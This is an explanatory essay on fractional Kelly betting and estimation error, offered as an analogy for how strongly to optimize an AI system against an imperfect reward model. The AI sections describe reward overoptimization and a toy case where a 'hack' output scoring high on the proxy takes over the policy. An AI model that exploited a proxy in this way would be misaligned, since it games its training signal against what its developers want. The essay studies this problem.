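# Fractional Kelly betting as a model for how hard to optimize an uncertain proxy

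## The Kelly rule, proxies and the question of how hard to optimize

The Kelly criterion, or Kelly rule, is a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet when more bets will follow. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) derived it from a problem in communication theory. Many gamblers and investors who use the rule stake only a fraction of what it gives, often half, which is called fractional Kelly betting. They do this mainly because they can only estimate their advantage, and too high an estimate leads to too large a stake.

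People who train AI systems face a problem that looks somewhat similar. What they want from a system is hard to measure, so they optimize the system against a measurable substitute, such as a score from a model trained on human ratings. A little optimization usually helps, but a lot can produce outputs that score very well and are worse than the system's earlier ones. The right amount therefore depends on how reliable the score is, much as the right stake depends on how reliable the bettor's estimate is. No established result in either field shows whether the bettor's answer also applies to training AI.

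### The Kelly stake

A bettor can bet as many times as they like on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The bets are at even odds, so a one-dollar bet on heads either wins or loses a dollar. The edge, meaning the expected profit per unit staked, is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

A bettor who wanted the highest possible expected wealth would stake everything on every toss, since each extra dollar staked adds 20 cents on average. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, points out that such a bettor is almost certain to be ruined in the long run, because a single loss takes everything. With this coin, the chance of surviving even ten tosses is 0.6%. Staking the smallest amount allowed avoids ruin but earns next to nothing. Under Kelly's rule, which falls between these extremes, the bettor stakes the same share f of current wealth each time, choosing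 the share at which wealth grows fastest over many bets.

Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. The logarithms of these multipliers add up over a run of bets, so the law of large numbers applies to their average. If p is the chance of winning and q = 1 − p the chance of losing, the average settles at

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f).

The growth rate is the expected change in the logarithm of wealth per bet. Its slope is p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f), which reaches zero at f = p − q. For the 60% coin, the Kelly stake is therefore 20% of current wealth. If a winning bet pays b units per unit staked instead of one, the same calculation gives f = (bp − q)/b, the edge divided by the odds.

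At a stake of 20%, the growth rate is 0.0201 per bet, enough to double the bettor's money about every 34 bets. The table below compares other stakes on the same coin. Its last two columns are for a bettor who starts with 100 dollars and makes 100 bets.

| Fraction of Kelly (c) | Stake (f) | Growth rate per bet | Wealth after exactly 60 wins | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.0150 | 450 dollars | 724 dollars |
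| 1 | 20% | 0.0201 | 749 dollars | 5,050 dollars |
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.0147 | 437 dollars | 33,900 dollars |
| 2 | 40% | −0.0024 | 78 dollars | 220,000 dollars |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but at double Kelly nearly all of it comes from a few extremely lucky runs. A bettor who wins the expected 60 times ends up with less than the original 100 dollars, even though every bet was favourable.

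### Why overbetting is worse than underbetting

When the edge is small, a simpler formula comes close to the growth rate and makes its shape easier to see. For small x, ln(1 + x) is roughly x − x²/2. Applying this to each outcome of the bet and averaging gives

g(f) ≈ f × edge − ½ f² × variance,

where the variance is that of the profit per unit staked. Strictly, the second term contains the average squared profit, as Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, show by taking the curvature of the growth curve at a stake of zero. The average squared profit exceeds the variance only by the square of the edge, though. For the 60% coin the two are 1 and 0.96, and for smaller edges the gap hardly matters.

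The first term is the ordinary gain from a favourable bet. The second is the growth lost to volatility when returns compound. For example, someone who loses 20% and then gains 20% has 96% of the original sum. Doubling the stake doubles the gain but quadruples the loss from volatility, so the best stake is finite. It equals the edge divided by the variance, and at that stake the loss from volatility is exactly half of the gain.

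If the bettor stakes c times this amount, the growth rate is c(2 − c) times the maximum, a relation that Thorp derives in the limit of many small bets. Half Kelly therefore gives three quarters of the maximum growth, and double Kelly gives none. The exact figures for the coin are close to this. Half Kelly's growth rate is 0.0150, which is 75% of the maximum of 0.0201, and double Kelly's is just below zero. A stake 10% too large or too small reduces growth by only about 1%.

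When the mistake is large, staking too much reduces growth more than staking too little by the same amount. The approximate curve misses this difference because it is a parabola, which is symmetric around its peak. The exact curve falls faster above the Kelly stake, because ln(1 − f) drops without limit as the stake approaches everything the bettor has. On the 60% coin, staking 20 percentage points too little means making no bet and having zero growth, while staking 20 points too much gives a growth rate of −0.0024. At 40 points too much (a 60% stake), the rate is −0.085, whereas staking too little never pushes it below zero. Thorp notes that beyond the stake at which growth returns to zero, about 39% for this coin, wealth almost surely shrinks towards nothing.

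Betting too much is also riskier than betting too little, even where the growth rates are nearly equal. A bettor who stakes one and a half times the Kelly amount gets about the same growth as one who stakes half of it, but with about three times the swings in the logarithm of wealth, because those swings are roughly proportional to the stake.

Another reason to bet less than the full Kelly stake is that bettors can misjudge their edge. The stake is proportional to the estimated edge, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two makes the stake off by the same factor. A bettor who estimates half the true edge loses a quarter of the growth, while one who estimates twice the true edge loses all of it. This asymmetry is most of the intuition for reducing the stake when the edge is uncertain, although a proper correction also has to account for how the estimate was made.

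### What information is worth to a bettor

Kelly's main aim was to give a practical meaning to Claude Shannon's measure of how much information gets through a noisy channel, and he used a gambler to illustrate it. In the paper's example, the gambler bets at even odds on baseball games between equally matched teams, and has a noisy private wire that carries the results before they become public. If the wire reports the right winner 60% of the time, betting on the reported team is equivalent to betting on the 60% coin.

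This gambler's maximum growth rate, using base-two logarithms, is 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q. At p = 0.6 this is 0.029 bits per bet. The table gives it as 0.0201 because it uses natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat (one bit is 0.693 nats). The same expression is Shannon's rate of transmission for the wire, which information theorists now call mutual information.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability of whatever happens. Before the wire reports, a game between equal teams has an entropy of one bit. After a report that is right 60% of the time, 0.971 bits remain, so the mutual information between the report and the result is 0.029 bits. Kelly proved in general that at fair odds, where each outcome pays the reciprocal of its probability, the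 largest growth rate a bettor can get from side information equals the mutual information between that information and the outcome. A wire that carries only noise adds nothing to the growth rate, while a perfect wire on an even game adds one bit per bet, which doubles the gambler's money each time.

This assumes that the bettor knows how reliable the wire is. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give a form of the result that drops the assumption, and it needs a quantity that is also central to AI training. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

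KL(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes x of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. If a bettor stakes money in proportion to their beliefs, their growth rate is the divergence of the truth from the odds minus the divergence of the truth from their beliefs, so they make money only if their beliefs are closer to the truth than the odds are.

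On the 60% coin, the true probabilities are 0.0201 nats from the even odds. The beliefs of a bettor who thinks the coin lands heads 70% of the time are 0.0226 nats from the truth, and the difference is −0.0024. This is the double-Kelly row again, because the bettor stakes 0.7 − 0.3 = 40%. The bettor backs the right side, but overestimating the probability of heads by ten percentage points turns a good bet into a losing one.

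### Proxies and Goodhart's law

In AI training, the true objective is what the people who set the task want, and a proxy is a measurable stand-in for it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains a company's software. The company wants software that keeps working and does what its users need, but the agent's training might reward the number of automated tests the code passes.

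For language models, the usual proxy is a reward model. OpenAI explains in a post on the mathematics of proxy optimization that judging whether an answer is helpful or accurate takes careful human work, so the company trains a second model to predict human preferences and optimizes against its predictions. The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes. To study the effect of those mistakes, researchers often use a stronger scorer, the gold reward, as a stand-in for the true objective, so they can track it alongside the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this set-up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that, as optimization against the proxy continued, the gold reward rose at first and then entered a range, called overoptimization, in which it fell.

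The general warning comes from economics and is older than machine learning. The popular form of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure. Regressional failure occurs because picking high scores also picks errors in the score. Extremal failure occurs when the search reaches unusual cases where the score no longer tracks the goal. Causal failure occurs when an intervention breaks the link between score and goal, and adversarial failure occurs when another party with different aims exploits the score.

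### Measuring how hard the optimization pushes

A bettor's stake is a number between zero and one. The strength of optimization also needs a scale, usually KL divergence. Before optimization, the model has some probability of giving each possible output to a prompt, and this distribution is called the base policy. Optimization moves probability towards outputs that the proxy scores highly, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the base policy measures how far it has moved. For example, if the base policy produces an output from some set one time in a hundred, a rule that keeps only outputs from that set has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

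Best-of-n is the simplest way to optimize. The model draws n outputs from the base policy, the reward model scores them, and the one with the highest score is the answer. To find the divergence, rank all possible outputs by proxy score on a scale u from 0 to 1. The base policy is uniform on this scale, and the highest of n draws has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

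KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. The divergence would be the full 2.773 nats if best-of-16 always returned an output from the top sixteenth of the distribution, but in 36% of cases none of the sixteen draws lands there. The divergence grows slowly with the number of samples. Best-of-1,000 reaches 5.9 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples.

The derivation assumes that each individual output has negligible probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general an upper bound on the divergence, and that it is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. Otherwise it can be far off. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples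 it draws. Repeats are rare enough in long answers from a language model that the formula usually works well.

Tilting multiplies the base probability of each output by exp(β × proxy score) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At β = 0 the base policy is unchanged, and as β grows, probability concentrates on the outputs with the highest scores. Developers often train language models to maximize the expected proxy score minus a penalty of λ for each nat of divergence from the base policy. The exact solution is the tilted policy with β = 1/λ, though reinforcement learning only approximates it in practice. (Beirami and colleagues write β for the penalty itself, so their β is the inverse of this one.)

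KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how hard a proxy has been optimized. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak, and they advise against using divergence to compare different methods, though it gives clean trends within one method.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with three possible outputs, a small example that shows both methods at work.

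The base policy gives two ordinary answers a probability of 49% each and a rare "hack" the remaining 2%. The three answers have true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the two ordinary answers correctly but scores the hack highest.

With these numbers, the proxy score keeps rising as optimization gets stronger, but the true objective, average acceptability, rises and then falls below its starting value. The base policy averages 0.74. Tilting by β = 30 raises the average to 0.86, mostly by moving probability from the second answer to the first. Tilting by β = 200 lowers it to 0.55, because the hack then has more than two thirds of the probability, and the average approaches 0.4 as tilting gets stronger still. Best-of-n follows the same pattern, with averages of 0.84 at n = 4, 0.76 at n = 16 and 0.54 at n = 64.

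### The question

As optimization strength increases, the true objective in this example rises, peaks and then falls below its starting point, much as the bettor's growth rate does as the stake increases. The two curves turn down for different reasons. Even a bettor who knows the coin's bias exactly does best by staking well under the whole bankroll, because volatility reduces long-run growth. The true objective falls only because one of the proxy's scores is wrong. Someone with a perfect proxy, and no other reason to stay near the base policy, would have no reason to stop optimizing.

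AI researchers treat the amount of optimization as something to choose. Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable system tends towards catastrophe when given a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, but that limiting its capability by the right amount yields valuable results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how large a divergence budget should be, given the amount of preference data behind the reward model. Both groups are in effect asking how much to stake, though neither frames the problem that way.

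Suppose optimization strength corresponds to the size of a bet. Full strength is the setting that would be best if the proxy were exactly right. Under tilting with a penalty λ on divergence, that setting is β = 1/λ. If the proxy is noisy, should we use only a fraction c of full strength, just as a bettor with a noisy estimate of the edge should bet only a fraction of the Kelly stake? If so, what fraction should we use?

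## Why a noisy estimate of the edge calls for a smaller bet

Suppose a bookmaker offers bets on a long series of coins at even odds, and a bettor can back either side. Half of the coins land heads 55% of the time and the other half land tails 55% of the time, so the edge on heads is either 0.1 or −0.1. The bettor estimates this edge for each coin. For both kinds of coin, the estimate is 0.1 too high half of the time and 0.1 too low the other half. The errors average zero, so the bettor does not systematically overestimate the edge on heads.

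The estimate is 0.2 or 0 for a coin that favours heads, and 0 or −0.2 for one that favours tails. The bettor skips the coins with an estimate of zero and bets on the rest, where the true edge is always half the size of the estimate. The full Kelly stake on an estimate of 0.2 is 20% of wealth, which is double Kelly for a 55% coin, so the bettor's wealth does not grow. A stake of 10% gives a growth rate of 0.005 on each coin the bettor backs, the highest possible for those coins.

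The errors in the bettor's estimates cancel out over all the coins, but not over the coins that look worth betting on. The bettor skips a good coin if an error makes it look bad, and bets too much on one whose edge is overestimated. Half Kelly corrects the overbetting exactly but doesn't recover the missed bets.

### The best fraction

Real edges and errors vary in size, so the general case uses their variances. Let μ be the true edge on a bet and m the bettor's estimate, which equals μ plus an error. Across all the bets on offer, true edges have mean zero and variance s². Errors have mean zero and variance τ², and are independent of the true edges. As with the coins, a negative edge means the other side of the bet is favorable, and the bettor can take either side.

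At even odds, the squared profit on a unit stake is always 1, so the earlier small-stake approximation for the growth rate becomes fμ − ½f². A bettor who stakes c times the Kelly stake on the raw estimate sets f = cm, which makes the growth rate cmμ − ½c²m². Over many bets, mμ averages s², because errors that are unrelated to the edges cancel out. But m² averages s² + τ², because squaring stops the errors from cancelling. This gives

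expected growth ≈ c·s² − ½c²(s² + τ²).

Estimation error therefore adds nothing to the average gain from betting, but it does add to the loss from volatility. The slope of this expression is s² − c(s² + τ²), which reaches zero at

c = s²/(s² + τ²).

The table applies the formula to bets whose true edges have a standard deviation of s = 0.1.

| Size of errors | Best fraction (c) | Growth at best fraction | Growth at half Kelly | Growth at full Kelly |
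|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 | 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0038 | 0.0050 |
| τ = s | 1/2 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| τ = 2s | 1/5 | 0.0010 | −0.0013 | −0.0150 |

With no estimation error, full Kelly is best. When the errors are as large as the edges, as with the coins, half Kelly is best and full Kelly earns nothing. When the errors are twice as large, the best fraction is one fifth and full Kelly loses money quickly. Half Kelly loses money too, because growth is negative above twice the best fraction, which is 0.4 here. Half Kelly loses money whenever τ is more than about 1.7 times s, so it is not a safe default.

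Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, consider a single full Kelly bet based on a noisy estimate. In the notation used here, its growth rate is half the difference between the squared edge and the squared error. They also ask whether bettors who knew the typical accuracy of their estimates could do better by allowing for it, and report finding this difficult in preliminary work. The formula suggests that this is because finding c requires knowing not only τ but also s, the typical size of true edges. If edges of any size were equally plausible, s² would have no limit and the best fraction would be 1.

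The same result also follows from the posterior mean, which is the average value of the unknown edge given both the estimate and what the bettor knew beforehand about edges in general. If edges and errors are both normally distributed, the posterior mean for an estimate m is m × s²/(s² + τ²). For a given stake, the growth rate increases linearly with the true edge, so the bettor does best by treating the posterior mean as the edge. Staking a fraction c of Kelly on the raw estimate is thus the same as staking full Kelly on the posterior mean. Without normal distributions, the posterior mean may not be linear in the estimate, but c is still the best constant multiplier.

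Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, derives the same fraction for trading strategies and warns against applying it twice. Many statistical methods already pull their estimates towards zero. If a method has halved its estimates to allow for noise, a trader who then stakes half Kelly is betting a quarter of Kelly on the original estimates, and gives up a quarter of the attainable growth. Li also shows that the fraction does not depend on the bettor caring about growth. Anyone who weighs average profit against a multiple of the squared profit should multiply their stake by the same c, although their starting stake will differ.

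### When the average bet has an edge

The derivation assumed that edges average zero over the bets on offer. A bettor who specializes in a soft market may know that the average bet there has an edge of, say, 2%. The estimate should then shrink towards 2%, and the posterior mean is

average edge + [s²/(s² + τ²)] × (estimate − average edge).

If s and τ are both four percentage points, the estimate moves halfway to the prior mean of 2%, and the right fraction of Kelly varies with the estimate. An estimate of 10% becomes 6%, so the bettor should stake 0.6 of what Kelly gives for the raw estimate. An estimate of 4% becomes 3%, which calls for 0.75 of Kelly, and an estimate of 1% becomes 1.5%, which calls for one and a half times Kelly.

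In this example, the best constant fraction is c = 0.56, which still achieves 93% of the growth that full shrinkage achieves. The calculation is the same as before, except that the average edge is no longer zero, so s² is replaced by the average squared edge, which is s² plus the square of the average edge.

More often, the average edge is negative because the bookmaker builds a margin into the odds. If the average edge is −5% and estimates again shrink halfway toward the average, an estimate of 10% becomes 2.5% and an estimate of 4% becomes −0.5%. The bettor should stake a quarter of Kelly on the first bet and nothing on the second. Using a constant fraction matters here because the bettor would keep making many small bets that are probably bad.

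Staking a fixed fraction c of the Kelly bet is equivalent to betting full Kelly after giving the odds a fixed weight of 1 − c in the estimated win probability. Morse shows this in *Fractional Kelly*. If the odds imply a win probability q and the bettor believes p, the Kelly stake is (p − q)/(1 − q). Replacing p with cp + (1 − c)q multiplies this stake by c. For example, a bettor who is offered even odds on heads, believes its probability is 60%, and stakes half Kelly bets the same fraction of their bankroll as a full Kelly bettor who believes it is 55%.

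*Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, though the bookmaker thinks it is 65% and the bettor thinks it is 55%. After a 5% margin, the bookmaker pays 2.71 units in total for each unit bet on tails. The bettor is right that tails is a good bet, but estimates the expected profit at 22% when it is really about 8%. The bettor's Kelly stake is therefore 12.9% of wealth instead of the correct 5%, and betting that much makes wealth shrink by about 0.3% per bet. Betting half the bettor's Kelly stake (half Kelly) would achieve about nine tenths of the maximum growth rate.

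### When the win probability is an estimate

Baker and McHale (2013) studied this problem for a single kind of bet with a fixed but unknown win probability, and Morse reproduces their main calculation. The bettor's estimate of the probability follows a Beta distribution, which is defined on the range from 0 to 1, with its mean at the true value and a standard deviation σ. Each possible estimate implies a Kelly stake. Baker and McHale multiply all of these stakes by the same shrinkage factor and look for the factor that maximizes the average growth rate over the distribution of estimates.

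The factor has no simple exact solution, so they found it numerically. For a bet at even odds with a true win probability of 70%, it is close to 1 when σ is 0.05, which is the standard deviation of an estimate from 84 observed results. It is about one half when σ is 0.2, which corresponds to about five results.

The earlier formula comes close to these figures. The edge at even odds is 2p − 1, so an error in p produces an error twice as large in the edge. Expanding the growth rate to second order, which is also how Baker and McHale get their approximate answer, gives

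c = edge²/(edge² + 4σ²).

For an edge of 0.4, this is 0.94 at σ = 0.05, 0.8 at σ = 0.1 and exactly 0.5 at σ = 0.2. The formula differs from the earlier one only in using the squared edge of one bet instead of the average over many bets.

That change is also the method's weak point, because the factor depends on the true edge, which the bettor does not know. Morse is uneasy about this and finds the approach neither fully Bayesian nor fully frequentist. In practice, a bettor would have to use the estimated edge in the formula too, and the formula would then shrink a lucky overestimate too little. Averaging over a population of bets avoids this but requires some record of how large true edges tend to be.

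Baker and McHale also proved that some shrinkage is always optimal in their model, whatever the distribution of the estimates, provided that the bettor can take either side of the bet. If the bettor can take only one side, shrinkage often still helps, but the best amount is slightly smaller. For example, if the bettor can back only heads and the true edge equals the standard error of the estimate, the best multiplier is 0.56 instead of 0.5. Less shrinkage is needed because estimates that favor tails now lead to no bet instead of a bet on the wrong side.

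### Fractional Kelly and shrinkage estimators

If investors knew the distribution of returns, full Kelly portfolios would by definition grow fastest, but in practice fractional Kelly portfolios often outgrow them. Rising and Wyner (2012), in *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, attribute this to estimation error.

For a portfolio of several assets, the approximate Kelly weights are the assets' average returns above the risk-free rate, multiplied by the inverse of their covariance matrix. Rising and Wyner show that if an investor moves each estimated average return a share α of the way towards the risk-free rate, all the weights shrink by the factor 1 − α. A fractional Kelly investor is thus a full Kelly investor with a different estimate of returns. Statisticians already know how to choose α so as to minimize the expected squared error of the estimate, and this gives investors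 a way to choose their fraction from data. For a single asset the answer is the same as before, with

c = excess return²/(excess return² + variance of the estimate).

As an example, take a stock that beats the risk-free rate by 5% a year on average, with a volatility of 20%. After sixteen years of data, the standard error of its average return is 20%/√16, or 5%, so the investor should hold half of the Kelly position. Getting to 80% of Kelly would take 64 years. (Rising and Wyner also give a simpler formula for long records. It would tell the investor with sixteen years of data to hold nothing, so it is not suitable for a record this short.)

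The Kelly position also depends on the stock's variance, but that is much easier to estimate. Sixteen years of daily prices would be enough to estimate the variance to within about 2% if returns were independent and normal. More frequent prices do not improve the estimate of the average return, because its accuracy depends only on the length of the record. Rising and Wyner cite strong evidence that errors in average returns harm portfolios far more than errors in variances or covariances.

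Rising and Wyner tested this with simulated returns for portfolios of 25 stocks, chosen at random from S&P 500 members that had traded continuously from 1999 to 2010. One portfolio used shrunken estimates of the average returns and ordinary estimates of the covariances. The other used the raw averages and the true covariances, which no real investor knows. Over 1,000 trials, the first portfolio lost far less growth to estimation error than the second. They conclude that fractional Kelly succeeds "not because of reduced risk, but because of reduced estimation error".

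The simulation supports the second half of that claim better than the first. It measures only lost growth, so it doesn't count the benefit of steadier returns, which an investor may also want. Rising and Wyner prove that an investor who minimizes lost growth plus λ times the variance of returns should hold 1/(2λ + 1) of the Kelly portfolio. At λ = ½ this is half Kelly, even with perfect knowledge of the market. Estimation error and a dislike of risk can therefore lead to the same fraction, so we can't tell from an investor's use of half Kelly which one motivated it. But estimation error, unlike a dislike of risk, also explains why the smaller position often grows faster.

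Hakobyan and Lototsky describe two other estimators that also lead to fractional Kelly strategies. One is designed to make the portfolio weights right on average, and the other to minimize the average loss of growth.

### How professional bettors have used it

*Why fractional Kelly?* (2023) reports Thorp's view that the main reason to stake half Kelly is that bettors tend to overestimate their chances of winning. Half Kelly gives them some protection against the negative growth that overbetting can cause. Thorp was the first to use the Kelly criterion in practice, in card counting at blackjack. He later applied it to sports betting and the securities markets, where he made about $80 billion of "bets" over thirty years.

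Part of this tendency arises without any psychological bias. The bettor with the coins had unbiased estimates and still overrated every coin that led to a bet. In the normal model, estimates exceed the average true edge behind them by a factor of 1 + τ²/s², which is two when errors are as large as edges. If wishful thinking also inflated every estimate by half, the best fraction would fall from one half to one third.

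In the same article's simulations, the win probability varied around 70% from bet to bet. A standard deviation of five percentage points lowered the best stake only from 40% to 38%. This does not conflict with Baker and McHale's much larger corrections, because the simulated bettor's figure of 70% was right on average for the bets being made and so needed little correction.

William Benter, who used a statistical model to bet on horse races in Hong Kong, also used fractional Kelly. According to Uhrín and colleagues, the model combined information about the horses with the betting odds in a single forecast. That is a form of shrinkage too, since it pulls the bettor's estimate towards the market's before any stake is calculated. A bettor who then stakes only a fraction of the Kelly bet needs a further reason, such as the error that remains in the forecast or a wish to avoid large drawdowns.

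Full Kelly can earn more than half Kelly when the forecast already includes the odds. In *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, Metel (2017) simulated bets on 6,000 races at Tokyo Racecourse, split into five random subsets. The model for the win probabilities included the probability implied by each horse's final odds. From a starting wealth of 500, full Kelly finished with an average of 1,039 and half Kelly with 743.

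The best strategy in the study finished with 1,244. It chose stakes that, given the uncertainty in the estimates, had at least a 99% probability of meeting a target level of expected growth. Compared with full Kelly, it bet on about half as many races, with more money on each, and staked 15% less in total. This resembles shrinkage towards a negative average edge, which removes the doubtful bets and keeps the strong ones, whereas half Kelly halves both.

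Metel's comparison probably overstates how well full Kelly performs. The paper describes fitting the model and simulating the bets on the same subsets of races, which would hide much of the losses from estimation error. Comparing strategies by average final wealth also favours larger stakes, as it did with the 60% coin. Uhrín and colleagues compared betting strategies on horse racing, basketball and football, and found that the formal strategies needed extra risk control in practice. They judged an adaptive version of fractional Kelly to be very suitable across a wide range of settings.

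### Recent work on estimation risk

Finance researchers use the term "estimation risk" for the danger of acting on wrong estimates. In *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025) cite MacLean, Thorp and Ziemba (2010), among others, for the Kelly rule's high sensitivity to such errors. Lillo and colleagues treat fractional Kelly mainly as a remedy for short-term risk and regard estimation risk as an open problem. Rising and Wyner take a different view, but they also study a different error. They deal with noise in estimates of average returns, while Lillo and colleagues study an investor who is wrong about how far prices move.

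In one example, a stock either rises by 50% or falls by a third in each period, with equal probability, while a bond pays 5%. The Kelly rule puts 20% of wealth into the stock. An investor who wrongly believes that the stock either triples or falls by two thirds would put in 46%, and would earn slightly less in the long run than if they held only the bond.

Lillo and colleagues add a put option to the investor's portfolio, which pays out when the stock falls below a set price. If the investor's beliefs are correct, the option makes no difference, because stocks and bonds alone can reproduce its payoff. If the beliefs are wrong, the portfolio with the option may do better or worse, depending on the direction of the error and how the investor combines the option with the stock. Because the investor doesn't know the direction, Lillo and colleagues combine two Kelly portfolios whose errors offset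 each other, and show that the mixture is robust to such errors in the long run. Their proof covers a simple market with two possible price moves, and it requires a traded option on the quantity the investor is unsure about. Most bettors have no such option and can only change the size of their stake.

Li's 2026 work connects the size of the stake to how the trader found the strategy. Li measures returns in units of their own volatility and supposes that the trader fits a model with d free parameters to n independent observations. The variance of the estimation error, τ², is then at least d/n. Li also assumes a ceiling ρ on the Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation) that any strategy could reach in one period, so s² is at most ρ². Putting both limits into the formula for c gives

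c ≤ 1/(1 + d/(ρ²n)).

The ratio d/(ρ²n) is the share of the data's information that the fit has used. When the ratio reaches one, the trader should stake at most half Kelly. Above one, betting full Kelly on the raw estimate has negative expected growth.

Thirty years of monthly data, for instance, provide 360 observations. If no strategy can exceed an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, then ρ² is 1/12 and ρ²n is 30. The most one should bet is then 75% of Kelly for a model with 10 free parameters, half for one with 30, and a third for one with 60. If the maximum annual Sharpe ratio were 0.5, the limit for the 10-parameter model would drop to 43%. Trying out many strategies also uses up information, but Li accounts for that separately.

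Traders have to assume the value of ρ, and the limit is only as reliable as that assumption. Li suggests that half Kelly is popular because competent researchers use up nearly all the information in their data. The idea is testable, but the popularity of half Kelly is weak evidence for it, since traders could also choose that fraction because they dislike volatility.

A trader can also raise the best fraction by reducing the error. Some fitting methods give noticeably different answers when the training data change slightly, and Li recommends averaging many such fits. Suppose that τ² equals s² and that half of τ² comes from this instability. Averaging ten fits whose instabilities are independent would lower τ² to 0.55 s² and raise the best fraction from 0.5 to about 0.65. Averaging cannot remove the error from having too little data, so for a given model and record it can at most bring the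 trader up to Li's limit.

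## Whether uncertainty by itself is a reason to bet less

For a single bet, uncertainty about the true odds is not by itself a reason to stake less than the full Kelly amount. People often justify fractional Kelly as a prudent response to that uncertainty, but a Bayesian, meaning someone who describes uncertainty about unknown quantities with probabilities, would object that a properly calculated win probability already reflects it. This objection helps identify which error a smaller stake fixes.

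### The case for full Kelly

Suppose a bettor can bet on heads at even odds with either of two coins. The first lands heads 60% of the time, and the bettor knows this. The second is equally likely to be a 50% coin or a 70% coin. The case for staking 20% of wealth on either coin rests on four premises:

1. The bettor wants the highest expected logarithm of wealth after the bet.
2. For a given stake f, the bet can end in only two ways, which add ln(1 + f) or ln(1 − f) to the logarithm of wealth.
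3. The expected change, p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), is linear in the win probability p. Averaging it over several possible values of p therefore gives the same result as putting in the mean of p.
4. The posterior mean of p takes account of everything the bettor knows, including how unreliable the data are.

The bettor should therefore stake full Kelly on the posterior mean, however widely the possible values are spread around it. At a stake of 20%, the second coin's growth rate is −0.0204 if it is a 50% coin and 0.0607 if it is a 70% coin. The average is 0.0201, the same as for the coin the bettor knows to be 60%. Halving the stake lowers growth to 0.0150 on both coins.

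The spread would not matter to a bettor with other preferences either. The expected utility of a single bet is linear in p for any utility function, so a more cautious bettor would stake less, but still the same amount on each coin.

Uncertainty affects later bets on the same coin because the bettor learns from the results. After one head, the uncertain coin's probability of heads rises to 61.7% and the Kelly stake to 23.3%. After one tail, they fall to 57.5% and 15%. Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, derive optimal policies for bettors with logarithmic utility who never observe the underlying parameters directly. The prospect of learning is no reason to change the current stake, provided that the bettor will see the result whatever the stake. In the long run, learning makes the uncertain coin better than the known one. Once the bettor has worked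 out which kind of coin it is, growth is zero on a 50% coin and 0.082 on a 70% coin. The average, 0.041, is twice the growth rate of the known coin.

The argument holds only if the bets come one at a time. Suppose a bettor bets on two coins at once, and the coins are equally likely to both have a 50% chance of heads or both have a 70% chance. The chance of two tails is then 17%, compared with 16% for two coins known to have a 60% chance of heads, and the best stake on each coin falls from 19.2% of wealth to 18.5%. A shared error in the estimated chances makes the results correlated, and the reduction in stake grows with the number of simultaneous bets that share the error.

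### What the Baker and McHale graph assumes

In the LessWrong forum post *Never Go Full Kelly* (2021), SimonM advised readers to cut their stakes according to how uncertain their estimates were. He cited Baker and McHale's graph as evidence, in which the best multiplier falls as the estimate gets noisier. The AI researcher Abram Demski raised the Bayesian objection in the comments.

Demski couldn't see why uncertainty alone would be a reason to bet less. If someone has logarithmic utility and gives a bet probability p, the Kelly stake follows, and p already includes any doubts about the model. Those doubts will affect how the bettor updates later, but not what the current bet is worth. Demski suggested that the graph might describe people whose probabilities were badly calibrated. (Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the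 time.) SimonM replied, "I have always assumed here that you are calibrated." Demski thought this conceded the argument, because the usual case for full Kelly applies when bettors can expect long-run frequencies to match their probabilities.

In the reply about calibration, SimonM had also written out the calculation that each of them seemed to have in mind. The two calculations differ in which quantity varies. The numbers from the second coin can illustrate both:

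- Suppose the bettor's probability is 60% and the truth is equally likely to be 50% or 70%. Full Kelly is best, as before.
- Suppose instead that the truth is 60% and the bettor's estimate is equally likely to be 50% or 70%. Full Kelly on the estimate means staking either nothing or 40%, and the average growth rate is slightly negative. Half Kelly means staking nothing or 20%, which is the best that any multiplier can do.

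Baker and McHale's graph shows the second calculation. The true probability is fixed at 70%, estimates vary around it, and the bettor acts on each estimate without adjusting it. Demski called this a "God's-eye view" because it evaluates a strategy as if the true probability were already known. A bettor has only the estimate, and needs to know what the true probability tends to be given that estimate.

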